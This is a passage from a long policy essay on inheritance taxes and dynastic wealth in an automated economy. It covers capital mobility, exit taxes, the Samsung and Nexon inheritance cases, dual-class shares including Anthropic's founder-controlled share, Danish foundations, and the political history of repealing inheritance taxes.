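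The sums at stake probably explain much of the difference. State estate tax is deducted from the estate before federal tax is calculated, so at today's 40% federal rate a 16% state tax costs the heirs 9.6% of the fortune, or $96 million on $1 billion. Swiss cantons mostly charged children only a few percent, and the typical rich pensioner had far less than a billionaire. Distance and language matter too. A New Yorker who already has a house in Florida can become a Florida resident without giving up much, whereas someone from Geneva who moves to an eastern canton has to live among German speakers.

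An American state can still gain revenue from an estate tax when some billionaires leave because of it. Moretti and Wilson estimated that a billionaire's death brought the state an average of $165 million, which for most states was more than the income tax lost from billionaires who left. But governments also respond to the fear of departures, and competition between Australian states ended death duties there within a few years.

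Neither study is much evidence about the rates an automated economy might need, because avoiding a 95% tax would save about six times as much as avoiding a 16% one, and far more people would think it worth moving abroad.

### Taxing people who leave

A government can discourage people from moving abroad with an exit tax, which usually treats them as having sold their assets on the day they leave and charges capital gains tax on the profit. Germany applies one to people who own at least 1% of a company, and the United States to people who renounce their citizenship and have a net worth of at least $2 million.

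Another method is to keep taxing people after they move abroad. Germany's inheritance tax covers German citizens for five years after they leave, and it also applies if the heir still lives in Germany. Britain's covers former long-term residents for three to ten years. The United States goes furthest, taxing the estates of its citizens wherever they live.

Suppose an American founder owns shares in a foreign company that cost almost nothing and are now worth $1 billion. Ignoring exemptions, there are three possibilities:

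- If she remains American until she dies, her estate owes $400 million, and the capital gain goes untaxed.
- If she and her heirs all give up their citizenship and live abroad, she pays an exit tax of about $238 million and her heirs owe no American tax when she dies.
- If she gives up her citizenship but her heirs remain American, she pays the exit tax and they owe 40% of the remaining $762 million, which brings the total to $543 million.

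American law thus makes renouncing citizenship financially unattractive unless the whole family goes. A founder who leaves before the company becomes valuable also pays very little exit tax, just as one who gives shares away early pays little gift tax.

### Could automated capital go anywhere?

Taxes of this kind do not depend on where a company keeps its machines. If an American owns robots in another country, they are still part of her estate. Mobile capital more directly threatens a country's taxes on businesses within its borders. The Sachverständigenrat's *Unternehmensteuern reformieren* (2025) already describes capital as especially mobile, and Trammell and Patel give three reasons why full automation would probably make it more so.

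First, owners rarely need to move a machine, because they can let it wear out and build the next one elsewhere. Suppose an investor who reinvests all income has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and from then on all new investment goes to the other. The table shows how long it takes until the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital.

| Return after depreciation | Capital that wears out each year | Time until the low-tax country has twice as much |
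|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 8.3 years |
| 5% | 30% | 1 year |
| 50% | none | 1 year |
| 50% | 30% | 6 months |

The 30% is the estimate for AI chips. In the second row, each country starts with $100 million of capital. After only a year, the high-tax country has $70 million and the other has $140 million. Fast depreciation thus makes capital mobile even when returns are ordinary.

Second, a factory today needs workers, often with rare skills, who can't all follow it to a tax haven. A factory run by robots would not need them. Third, companies might put capital in international waters or in space, where no country has territory.

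The last possibility offers only a limited escape, because under international law a ship is subject to the country whose flag it flies, and a satellite to the country that registered it. An owner can pick a lenient country, as shipping companies do with Panama and Liberia, but other governments can put pressure on that country or refuse to trade with the owner.

For now, AI capital is also hard to move because it depends on permits, power and advanced chips. A large data center takes years to get permits and a grid connection, and its buildings and power lines last much longer than its chips. An owner who wants to rebuild elsewhere within a year has to find another site with hundreds of megawatts to spare. Trammell and Patel mention that American companies are building in the Gulf states because of their oil, not their workers. That supports their point about labor, but it also shows that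 energy limits where the capital can go. One company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, so a few governments can influence who gets them.

These constraints give governments some power to tax AI companies during the transition. They would weaken if robots could build power plants and chip factories almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel also worry that a low-tax country could attract so much capital that it outgrew the rest of the world combined. Switzerland gave way on bank secrecy because its banks needed the American market. A haven that large would not need that market, and it could also shelter owners and their records from foreign inheritance taxes.

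## When the inherited asset is control of a company

A family can also pay the tax in full and still run the company it inherited. A majority of the votes gives control, and a much smaller share is often enough when the other shares are spread among many holders, so heirs can give up a lot of shares before they lose control. A tax heavy enough to stop a fortune from growing may therefore do little to reduce the power that comes with it.

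### Samsung's 12 trillion won

Lee Kun-hee, the chairman of Samsung, died in October 2020 and left about 26 trillion won in shares, real estate and art. His widow, Hong Ra-hee, and their three children owed 12 trillion won ($8 billion) in inheritance tax, or 46% of the estate, according to Dawn's *Samsung family pays record $8bn in inheritance taxes* (2026). They paid it in six installments between 2021 and 2026.

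The 12 trillion won bill was the most inheritance tax any family in South Korea had ever paid. DigitalToday, a Korean news site, reports that it was about 50% more than the 8.2 trillion won of inheritance tax the whole country paid in 2024. Dawn reports that it was only half of that year's revenue, but 12 trillion is 1.46 times 8.2 trillion, which fits DigitalToday's comparison.

A 46% tax every 30 years would cancel a growth gap of about 2% a year, enough for a thrifty family that earns 10%. Yet Lee Kun-hee's son, Lee Jae-yong, now has more control of the Samsung group than before his father died. His stake in Samsung C&T, the de facto holding company, rose from 17.48% to 22.01%, and his stake in Samsung Life Insurance rose from 0.06% to 10.44%. Samsung C&T is a major shareholder in Samsung Life, which owns shares in the chipmaker Samsung Electronics. Lee directly owns less than 2% of Samsung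 Electronics.

The tax applied to few of the holding company's shares, because the estate held only about 3% of them. Lee had bought into one of the company's predecessors in the 1990s and already owned his 17.48% when his father died. Most of the estate's value was in Samsung Electronics shares, which the family could sell without giving up its position in the holding company at the top of the ownership chain.

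The heirs also divided the estate in a way that favored Lee. In *상속세 다 낸 삼성家, 지분 재배치*, for the Korean site iNews24, 박 (2026) reports that they split most of the shares in the proportions set by law, a third for the widow and two ninths for each child, but that Lee received half of the Samsung Life shares and his mother none. His mother and sisters then sold shares to help pay the tax, while he relied mainly on dividends and loans. In April 2026 Hong sold Samsung Electronics shares worth 3.1 trillion won, according to Bloomberg Government's *Samsung Family Member Sells $2.1 Billion Worth of Shares* (2026).

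Hong has since passed much of what she kept to her son. In January 2026 she gave him all her Samsung C&T shares, and the company later cancelled some of its own shares, which raised every other shareholder's percentage stake. In October he bought 1.9 trillion won of Samsung Electronics shares from her so that she could repay loans she had taken out to pay the tax (박, 2026, *홍라희, 이재용에 삼성전자 1.9조 매각⋯'12조 상속세' 막바지*). Samsung argues that the sale should not be seen as strengthening his control, since the family's combined stake is unchanged.

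The Samsung chairman's mother agreed to give him another 2.6 trillion won of shares in November. *Samsung chairman to receive Samsung Electronics shares worth $1.94 bil. from mother* (Nam, 2026) puts the gift tax at about 1.56 trillion won. That is 60% of the shares' market value, because South Korea's top rate is 50% and the law values a controlling shareholder's shares at a fifth above the market price. Oh Il-sun, who heads a corporate research institute in Seoul, told 박 that a gift lets a parent choose which child gets the shares, whereas an inheritance may split them among several heirs. Dividing a fortune among children normally weakens it, but this family has divided its money much more evenly than its control of the company.

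The family was also lucky that demand for AI memory chips lifted its net worth from about $20.1 billion to $45.5 billion in the year to March 2026. A fortune that loses 46% has to grow by 86% to recover, and this one grew by 126% in that year. The gain was about three times the whole tax bill. Paying in installments let the heirs keep many of their shares until the boom, but the tax would still have been 12 trillion won if the shares had collapsed.

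### Nexon pays in shares

Another Korean family paid most of its inheritance tax in shares instead of money. Kim Jung-ju, the founder of the online game developer Nexon, died in 2022. The next year his wife, Yoo Jung-hyun, and their two daughters gave the finance ministry 29.3% of NXC, Nexon's holding company. The shares were worth about 4.7 trillion won. Bloomberg Tax's *Nexon Heirs Pay Inheritance Tax With Shares Worth Billions* (2023) reported that this made the state the second-largest shareholder, behind Yoo with 34%. Each daughter had 16.8%.

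The family therefore kept almost 68% of the company. Under Korean law, mergers and other major decisions need two thirds of the votes cast, so the state could not block them. It repeatedly tried to auction its shares and failed. DigitalToday points out that NXC is not listed on a stock exchange, and that even a buyer of the state's whole stake could not control the company.

In May 2026 NXC agreed to buy back 6.68% of its shares from the state for 1.02 trillion won. The finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, called the deal a success because the price of 5,558,000 won a share was higher than the 5,534,000 won at which the ministry had accepted the shares. The gain was 0.4% over about three years. According to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Resell 1 Trillion Won Worth of NXC Shares*, Koo also said the price included a premium for control. If so, the heirs probably got credit for a similar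 premium in 2023, even though the shares gave the state no control.

The buyback also reversed part of the tax's effect on ownership. Once NXC cancelled the shares, the state's stake fell from 30.6% to 25.7% and everyone else's rose from 69.4% to 74.3%. If NXC bought all of the state's shares, the family would own all of a somewhat smaller company, much as if the company had paid the tax in cash a few years late. In November 2026 NXC agreed to buy another 290 billion won of shares, this time from the family. Some observers think the family needed the money to repay loans it took out to pay the tax (정, 2026, *넥슨 오너 일가, NXC 지분 2900억 추가 현금화···배경은*). The family and its companies still own more than 70%.

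Payment in kind could slowly end a family's control of a company if the state kept the shares. A family that started with 97% of the company and handed over 30% of its shares in each generation would have 68% left after the first generation and 48% after the second.

To avoid forced sales, Koo has suggested that the government's planned sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, could make use of shares received as tax once parliament has passed the law. The fund could hold NXC shares for decades, collecting dividends and keeping its part of any growth, instead of accepting whatever price the only willing buyer offers. At a 50% return, a stake doubles in value in less than two years, so selling early would be expensive unless the state reinvested the money equally well. But the fund would have no more influence over NXC than the ministry has now.

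### Votes without value

NXC and Nexon form a simple pyramid, in which a family owns one company that controls another. NXC has 46.38% of Nexon's votes (김, 2026, *지배구조 효율화에 4조 태웠다···다시 고개든 넥슨 '매각설'*). The family owns a little over 70% of NXC, so its indirect stake in Nexon is only about a third, but it directs all of NXC's votes, which other shareholders would struggle to defeat.

Adding layers of companies lets a family keep control with a smaller share of the ownership. Suppose a family owns a business through a chain of companies, each of which owns all of the next. To pay an inheritance tax, the family sells 49% of every company in the chain to outside investors and keeps 51% at each level.

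| Companies in the chain | Part of the value the family keeps | Highest tax it can pay without losing control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 2 | 26% | 74% |
| 3 | 13% | 87% |
| 4 | 7% | 93% |

In practice the limits are somewhat lower, because investors pay less for shares that give them no control. Still, a family with four companies in its chain might keep control even after paying Japan's 90% tax. The occupation authorities in Japan also dissolved the holding companies at the top of the zaibatsu, and the country banned new ones until 1997.

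Dual-class shares have a similar effect without the layers. The company gives some shares more votes than others. Suppose a founder owns 20 million of a company's 100 million shares. Each of her shares has ten votes and every other share has one, so she has 200 million of the 280 million votes. At each death, the heirs sell 40% of their shares to pay a 40% tax, and the shares they sell drop to one vote each, as is usual.

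| Owner | Share of the value | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | 20% | 71% |
| Children | 12% | 58% |
| Grandchildren | 7% | 44% |
| Great-grandchildren | 4% | 31% |

The great-grandchildren could probably still run the company, since small shareholders rarely vote together. More than a century after Henry Ford founded the Ford Motor Company, his family has 40% of the votes with about 2% of the shares.

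The result changes if the children have to pay the tax in ten-vote shares that keep their extra votes. The state then gets 80 million votes, and the children's portion of the vote falls to 43% immediately. But a government that wanted to stay out of business decisions might never use its votes. The children would then account for 60% of the votes cast, slightly more than if they had sold the shares to the public.

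Dual-class shares have become much more common. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Founders argue that the extra votes protect long-term plans from impatient investors, and Ritter's data give some support for this. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while single-class ones have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders are usually still in charge three years after a listing, so these returns provide little evidence that their grandchildren should control the company.

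### Anthropic's deciding share

The AI company Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, separated votes from economic value even more completely when it went public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no economic rights. Founder LLC, whose members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders, holds this share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this voting power doesn't depend on how many other shares the founders own and isn't diluted when the company issues more ordinary shares.

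Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. By Lichtenberg's figures, each had about 240 million shares, worth around $20 billion at the $83 listing price given in Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Together they owned roughly 10% of the company. If they keep their pledges, they will own about 2%, and their children will inherit no more than if the government had taken 80% of the shares in tax. The founders will still control the company, with 50.1% of the votes.

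Charities that are given shares do not always control the votes either. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that two charities have irrevocably given the votes on their Anthropic shares to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The founders' control has limits. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that four of the seven founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they don't, its votes follow those of ordinary shareholders. The founders and ordinary shareholders together elect only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as letting the founders overrule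 the trust if the employees side with them.

### Could the founders' children inherit it?

The Class F share has no expiry date. It disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so at least five have to die or leave.

The children of Anthropic's founders can inherit ordinary shares, with one vote each, like anyone else's heirs. The founders' power passes separately, to successors they can name and rank confidentially, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026). If a founder could name a daughter, she might gain a say over half the votes in one of the world's most powerful companies. An inheritance tax would probably take very little, because the share behind those votes pays nothing.

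How long such successors could last depends on whether they count towards the minimum of three. Lichtenberg describes the minimum as applying to the original seven. On that reading, successors could fill empty seats for a time, but the founders' majority would end when the fifth founder left, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. The founders' control would then last for a lifetime but would not become dynastic. If successors did count, the arrangement could outlast several generations of inheritance taxes.

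### Danish companies without heirs

Denmark has much longer experience of passing control to a board, and foundations control several of its largest companies. The founder permanently gives a controlling stake to a foundation, which has no owners. The foundation's board votes the shares, follows a charter and spends much of the dividends on causes such as research and the arts.

The brewer J. C. Jacobsen, who had fallen out with his son Carl, left the Carlsberg brewery to a foundation he had set up in 1876. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the foundation's board from among its own members, so control of Carlsberg passes from one group of scholars to the next. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk with about 28% of its shares but 77% of its votes. Many American founders have similarly outsized voting power, but the foundation has no children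 to inherit its votes. In 2025 it used those votes to replace most of the company's board.

A foundation can still include the family, though. Another foundation controls the shipping group A.P. Moller-Maersk, and the founder's great-grandson, Robert Uggla, became the group's chairman in 2022. The important question is who chooses the board. A foundation whose board can pick relatives of the founder may preserve a dynasty more reliably than private ownership, since no heir can sell the shares.

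Anthropic's trust resembles a Danish foundation in that its trustees choose directors without owning the business. But most of Anthropic's profits belong to private shareholders, while a Danish foundation receives its share of the profits as well as the votes. The Danish model therefore limits both inherited wealth and inherited control, at least for the part of the company the foundation owns. Its drawback is that no owner can dismiss a bad board. Danish authorities supervise the foundations, but they would have to do so much more strictly if one controlled a very powerful AI company.

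### Votes that expire

A more modest reform would let founders keep their extra votes for a limited time. Many companies already reduce ten-vote shares to one vote when the owner sells them, but they often make an exception for transfers to relatives and family trusts. That exception makes the control hereditary. If the extra votes on the founder's shares in the example ended at her death, her children would have 12% of the value after tax and 12% of the votes instead of 58%.

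Ending founders' extra votes at death, like taxing at death, would do little about trusts or very long-lived founders. An expiry on a fixed date would cover both, and many large investors favor a limit of about seven years, after which the other shareholders can vote to extend it. The extra votes must not count in that vote, or the founders could renew their own power. Even seven years may be long for an AI company, since one growing 50% a year would be 17 times as large by then.

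If dual-class shares were limited, families could still keep control through pyramids of companies with ordinary one-vote shares, so the limit would work best alongside a limit on the number of layers in a pyramid. The United States has taxed dividends between companies since 1935, which makes each extra layer more expensive. Tall pyramids became rare there, although economists disagree about how much the tax contributed.

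Stock exchanges can impose expiry dates only on companies that want a listing. A family whose company finances itself from profits may never need a listing, and high returns would make self-financing easier. Paying inheritance tax in voting shares would still reduce such a family's control, provided the state used the votes and did not sell the shares back to the company.

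## How inheritance taxes are won and repealed

An inheritance tax can limit dynasties only if governments keep it for decades, because most fortunes pass to heirs once in a generation. If there is a 10% chance that politicians repeal the tax in each four-year term, the chance that it lasts 30 years is only about 45%. Families who expect repeal can also keep their wealth in trusts until it comes.

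### War and equal sacrifice

For most of the nineteenth century, governments that taxed inheritances did so at very low rates. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) uses top rates in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000 to test two explanations for why they later rose. Poorer people might have demanded steep taxes once they could vote, or governments might have introduced them when they needed mass armies. The paper compares how much rates rose in countries that gave more people the vote, or mobilized for war, with how much they rose elsewhere over the same years.

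They found little sign that extending the vote mattered and very strong evidence that mass mobilization did. They counted a country as mobilized if it was at war and had at least 2% of its population in the military. Britain's top rate, for example, rose from 20% in 1914 to 40% in 1919. In neutral Sweden, the top rate on what children inherited rose by only six percentage points, to 10%.

Their explanation is about fairness. Conscription forced young men, most of them without property, to risk their lives, while many rich people were too old to fight and some made money from the war. Trade unionists in Britain demanded that the government conscript wealth as well as men. In peacetime, supporters of the tax had no comparable sacrifice to point to. *Is the Estate Tax Doomed?*, a later essay by the same two researchers, argues that estate taxes survive when their supporters can show that the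 taxes ensure shared sacrifice in a collective effort.

War also makes governments desperate for money, but that alone doesn't explain why they taxed large estates so heavily, since those taxes never raised much. A more serious problem is that there were only two world wars, and they changed many other things at the same time, including the strength of labor parties.

### Sweden did it in peacetime

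Sweden stayed out of both world wars but still had one of the steepest inheritance taxes in the world. *Swedish Inheritance and Gift Taxation (1885–2004)* (Du Rietz, Henrekson and Waldenström, 2012) shows that parliament raised the rates in 1918 and 1920 to pay for defense, as Scheve and Stasavage might expect. The big increases came after the Social Democrats took office in 1932. Their finance minister, Ernst Wigforss, had written a critical report on inherited wealth in 1928. Parliament rejected his estate tax but doubled the top inheritance tax rate for children to 20%. The Social Democrats got their estate tax in 1948, which brought the combined top rate to 60%.

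Henrekson and Waldenström (2016) conclude in *Inheritance taxation in Sweden, 1885–2004* that ideology was the main reason Sweden raised its inheritance tax from the 1930s to the 1960s, and that the pressures of war mattered mostly during the First World War. A country can therefore adopt steep rates without fighting a war. It may still have helped that Britain and the United States had already made such rates look normal.

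Rich Swedes had time to prepare for the estate tax, which began in 1948. In 1947 they gave away so much that the gift tax raised more than the inheritance tax, the only time it ever did. Some set up family foundations and holding companies. The estate tax raised half of what the government had expected, although almost one estate in six was large enough to owe it. A government commission proposed abolishing it, and from 1959 Sweden relied on a steeper inheritance tax instead.

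### How Sweden came to tax the middle class

Du Rietz and colleagues calculated how much tax two children would have paid on the same kinds of inheritance in different years. Their example includes a small firm worth ten times a production worker's annual wage, a medium firm worth 100 times that wage and a large firm worth 1,000 times.

| Year | Large family firm | Medium family firm | Small family firm | Person of average wealth |
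|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 18% | 8% | under 3% | 0% |
| 1973 | 66% | 44% | 16% | 0% |
| 2004 | about 10% | just under 10% | just under 3% | over 5% |

The 1973 tax rates were so high that politicians worried that children might be unable to take over their parents' companies. From 1974 the tax office accepted much lower valuations of a firm's stock and equipment, and the rate for the large firm fell to about 25% in a single year. From 1978 the office taxed only 30% of the book value of unlisted companies of any size. Heirs to similar fortunes not held in a family firm paid two to three times as much tax.

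Meanwhile, inflation and rising house prices pushed ordinary families into the tax. Before 1933, an heir had to inherit several hundred years' worth of a worker's wages to reach the top bracket. By the end, about two and a half years' worth was enough, although the top rate had fallen to 30%. The children of someone with average wealth paid a higher rate than the heirs to a family firm worth ten years' wages.

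Henrekson and Waldenström argue that this combination destroyed the tax's legitimacy. The tax also raised only 0.1–0.2% of GDP, which Du Rietz and colleagues estimate was 2–4% of what Swedes inherited.

Sweden's Social Democrats, who had built up the inheritance tax, also ended it. According to the IEA's *How high-tax Sweden abolished its disastrous inheritance tax*, they appointed an inquiry in 2002, amid concern about how Swedish capital taxes worked in a globalized economy. The founders of IKEA and the packaging company Tetra Pak had both moved abroad, and the IEA says taxes were the main reason. In June 2004 the inquiry recommended large cuts. Business owners protested that these did not go far enough, and in September the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left Party agreed on full repeal. Parliament later changed the repeal date from January 2005 to 17 December 2004, so that the heirs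 of more than 500 Swedes who died in the Indian Ocean tsunami would not have to pay.

It is still unclear why the left-wing parties agreed to the repeal. According to one participant, whom Du Rietz and colleagues cite, the Social Democrats and the Left Party traded votes. A higher exemption would have dealt with the middle-class complaint but might not have saved the tax for long, because Sweden also repealed its annual wealth tax three years later.

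### Queensland starts a race

Australians paid death duties to both their state and the federal government. Exemptions had not kept up with inflation. Legalwise Seminars' *Death and Taxes* explains that a family home could be taxed twice, once when it passed to the surviving spouse and again when it passed to the children.

Joh Bjelke-Petersen, the conservative premier of Queensland, exempted spouses from death duties in 1975, after a Brisbane newspaper had run a series of articles about unfair cases. Two years later he surprised his own treasurer by announcing that Queensland would abolish the duties. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, describes how his ministers, the tourism authority and business groups then advertised Queensland as a tax haven for retirees from the southern states.

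Many retirees in Sydney and Melbourne sold their homes and moved to the Gold Coast, though the beaches and weather must also have attracted them. The federal government ended its inheritance duty in 1979. South Australia and Western Australia followed Queensland by ending theirs in 1980, then Victoria and New South Wales in 1981, and Tasmania in 1982. All of Australia stopped taxing inheritances within about five years, with the support of both major parties.

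The United States had faced the same threat half a century earlier, when Florida banned inheritance taxes in its constitution in 1924 to attract rich residents. Congress responded with the federal credit for state taxes, which gave rich people little reason to move until it was phased out after 2001. Australia had no such credit and couldn't have created one after abolishing its federal duty.

The Swiss evidence in an earlier section suggests that fear of rich people leaving can lead governments to repeal a tax, even if few would leave. A government can easily see when a rich retiree leaves, but has much more trouble seeing who stays and would have paid the tax.

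### Taxes that raise too little to defend

Limberg and Seelkopf (2023), in *Revenue, Redistribution, and the Rise and Fall of Inheritance Taxation*, collected data on when countries around the world introduced and repealed inheritance taxes. They argue that the tax is safe from repeal as long as the government depends on the revenue. Once income tax and value added tax raise far more, the government can do without it, and its supporters have to defend it purely as a way to redistribute wealth, which is always controversial.

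Sweden and Australia fit this explanation, but Britain has kept its inheritance tax even though it became small. Duff's *Abolition of Wealth Transfer Taxes* (2005) reports that British revenue from taxes on estates and gifts fell from 0.7% of GDP in 1972 to 0.2% in 2002.

EUI, a university in Florence, summarizes the same research as finding that democracies have been less likely than other governments to repeal the tax. That counts against some observers' view that repeal is a sign that the rich have captured democracy. It doesn't contradict Scheve and Stasavage, who asked whether democracy leads governments to adopt high rates. Democracy could do little to create a steep tax but still help to preserve an existing one.

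If revenue protects an inheritance tax from repeal, a tax heavy enough to limit dynasties might be easier to keep than the light ones that countries repealed. If inheritances equal 9% of national income and the government actually collects 40% of them, the tax would raise 3.6% of national income, around 20 times what the average OECD country with such a tax collects now. A government that lost that revenue would have to cut services or raise other taxes. But to collect that much, it would probably have to tax many moderately rich families, who have far more votes than billionaires do.

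### The campaign against the "death tax"

In the United States, campaigners won popular support for repealing the estate tax, which only about 2% of estates paid. Michael Graetz and Ian Shapiro's *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (2005) describes the coalition of rich families, small-business groups and conservative activists behind the campaign. In the 1990s the coalition persuaded Republican politicians to call the tax the "death tax", a name that suggests everyone who dies will owe it.

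The coalition presented farmers and small-business owners as the main victims of the tax. But when the New York Times reporter David Cay Johnston asked the American Farm Bureau Federation in 2001 to name a farm lost to the tax, the federation, which supported repeal, could not name one. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed repeal, reported in 2006 that 18 families worth a total of $185 billion had financed and coordinated much of the lobbying.

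Congress passed a gradual repeal of the estate tax in 2001. Under Senate rules, a tax cut that passed with fewer than 60 votes could not add to deficits after ten years, so the law abolished the tax for 2010 only and scheduled the old version to return in 2011.

| Year of death | Exemption per person | Top rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $675,000 | 55% |
| 2002 | $1 million | 50% |
| 2006 | $2 million | 46% |
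| 2009 | $3.5 million | 45% |
| 2010 | no tax required | none |
| 2011 | $5 million | 35% |
| 2013 | $5.25 million | 40% |
| 2018 | $11.2 million | 40% |
| 2026 | $15 million | 40% |

The heirs of Dan Duncan, a Texas pipeline billionaire who died in March 2010, could inherit about $9 billion without paying any estate tax. If he had died three months earlier, the tax could have been about $4 billion.

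Supporters of permanent repeal came closest in June 2006, when 57 senators voted to proceed with it, three fewer than they needed. Since then, Congress has mostly raised the exemption. The 2017 tax law doubled it, and the 2025 law set it at $15 million with no expiry date. Adjusted for inflation, that is about 12 times the 2001 exemption.

A higher exemption makes little difference to a billionaire. The tax on a $1 billion estate left to children is still $394 million before any tax planning, and trusts save such a family much more than the exemption does. But the higher exemption has freed nearly everyone else from the tax, including most of the farmers and shop owners whose stories made repeal popular. The United States still has its tax more than 20 years after Sweden repealed its own, perhaps because Sweden kept applying its tax to the middle class. Few Americans pay the tax, though,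 and it raises little money, which would make it vulnerable to repeal if Limberg and Seelkopf are right.

### What people object to

Some people would oppose the tax even if they knew who pays it. Suppose two sisters earn the same salary and pay the same income tax, but one spends everything on travel while the other saves for her children. Only the saver's money is taxed again. Many people find this unfair, and many also think providing for one's children is a right or even a duty. The complaint about double taxation is weaker for the largest fortunes, because they often consist of untaxed gains on shares.

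Researchers can study such principles by inventing heirs and estates, varying the details at random, and asking people what tax would be fair. Germans who judged cases like these proposed higher rates for larger bequests and richer heirs, and lower rates for close relatives, family homes, and family businesses. They also accepted higher rates if the government needed to reduce its deficit. Jakurti, in *Preferences for Inheritance Taxation in Europe* (2026), used the same method on a much larger scale, with 8,106 people in eleven countries, to study public debt and whether larger inheritances should face higher rates.

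The German answers support a progressive tax rather than repeal, but they also show why business relief is so hard to remove. People who sympathize with family bakeries support an exemption that saves the most money for the heirs of billion-euro companies.

Other opposition comes from mistaken beliefs about who pays. Ilyana Kuziemko and three co-authors tested this in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), an online experiment with about 4,000 Americans. They gave information about inequality and taxes to a randomly chosen part of the group. Most of this information changed people's views of inequality but hardly affected which policies they wanted. But learning how few estates pay the estate tax more than doubled support for it.

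Information about inheritance itself can also change minds. *Salience of Inherited Wealth and the Support for Inheritance Taxation* describes an experiment, run after Sweden repealed its inheritance tax, in which Swedish participants learned how much of the country's wealth is inherited and how this makes opportunities unequal. Support for an inheritance tax rose significantly, and by almost the same amount among rich and poor. The information seems to have worked partly by making people more likely to think that luck determines who succeeds.

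Attitudes to the rich may be another source of support. Baute, Bellani and Hecht's *Deservingness of the Rich, Wealth Taxation, and the Paradox of Inheritance* reports a German experiment with 6,018 people. The larger a fortune was, the less people thought its owner deserved it.

These experiments probably overstate what a government could achieve with an information campaign. Participants heard one side and answered straight away, whereas voters hear both sides for months. The people who would gain most from the tax are also the least likely to have an opinion about it. In England and Wales, homeowners and their children tend to have firm views on inheritance tax, while renters with little wealth often have none. A politician who cuts the tax can therefore please homeowners without angering these renters.

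### Switzerland rejects a 50% tax

On 30 November 2025, Swiss voters rejected one of the steepest inheritance taxes any democracy has considered in recent decades. The youth wing of the Social Democrats proposed a federal tax of 50% on everything above 50 million francs that a person gave away or left at death, with no exception for spouses, children or companies. The revenue would have paid for climate policy. About 78% voted against the tax, and it lost in every canton.

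The tax would have taken 475 million francs from an estate of 1 billion. A 50% tax every 30 years would offset a growth gap of about 2.3% a year, which is enough when returns are ordinary.

Few voters can have expected to pay the tax themselves, since only around 2,500 people in Switzerland had that much wealth. A 2015 proposal for a 20% tax with an exemption of just 2 million francs had done slightly better, with 29% in favor. Voters' mistakes about who would pay are therefore a poor explanation of the result.

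Many voters probably feared that the richest taxpayers would leave and that everyone else would have to make up the lost revenue. Peter Spuhler, who controls the train maker Stadler Rail, said he would have to emigrate to protect his company. Some voters may also have disliked the climate spending or the party's youth wing. The Swiss do accept some taxes on wealth, as all 26 cantons charge one every year, but at much lower rates.

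### California votes on its billionaires

A year later, California held a closer vote on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on billionaires' net worth rather than a tax on inheritances. The healthcare workers' union behind it said it would raise about $100 billion for healthcare and education. The measure lost by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, 2026, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*). California voters had already abolished the state's inheritance tax in 1982.

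Proposition 40 would have done little to stop dynasties. If a family's wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the economy, a one-time 5% tax sets the family back about two and a half years. If the gap were 10 points, the family would recover its position in six months.

Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat the tax, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. The billionaires' spending was less than 0.4% of the $100 billion at stake. For them as a group, it would have been worthwhile even if it had raised the chance of defeating the tax by only half a percentage point.

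Opponents of the tax also put rival measures on the ballot. *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes* (Kiernan, 2026) lists the Google co-founder Sergey Brin among the funders and describes how these measures forced the union to spend most of its money early, on collecting signatures. The union had little left to answer advertisements that called the tax a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts.

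One of the rival measures, Proposition 42, passed by about 2.6 percentage points. It prohibits new state taxes on personal property, including shares, business holdings and intellectual property. Billionaires gave $159 million to the campaign for it, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections for their wealth* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). Its supporters, including firefighters' and police unions, promoted it as a way to protect pensions. The union that sought the tax wants to try again in 2028, but it would now have to overcome this ban as well.

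Nobody can know whether the money decided the result. Proposition 40 would have tied if 2.8% of voters had switched sides, and such a lopsided campaign could plausibly have moved that many. But billionaires were not the only opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's largest teachers' union argued that a one-time tax would not solve California's financial problems. LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) reports that the same voters approved a tax on high incomes. They were therefore not against taxing the rich in general.

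The argument about retirement accounts would also be hard to correct the way Kuziemko and her co-authors corrected beliefs about the estate tax, because it was a prediction about what later laws might do, and nobody can disprove such a prediction before the vote. Supporters could have answered it by writing a permanent exemption for small savers into the law, if they had had the money to publicize it.

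### When the state needs neither workers nor soldiers

All these votes took place in countries that still depended on their citizens' work. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, worries that democracy may not outlast that dependence. In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), he builds on a theory that industrialization spread democracy because it gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could organize. Workers who could stop production by striking were in a good position to demand the vote. If AI does the work, they lose this power and may then lose their political rights.

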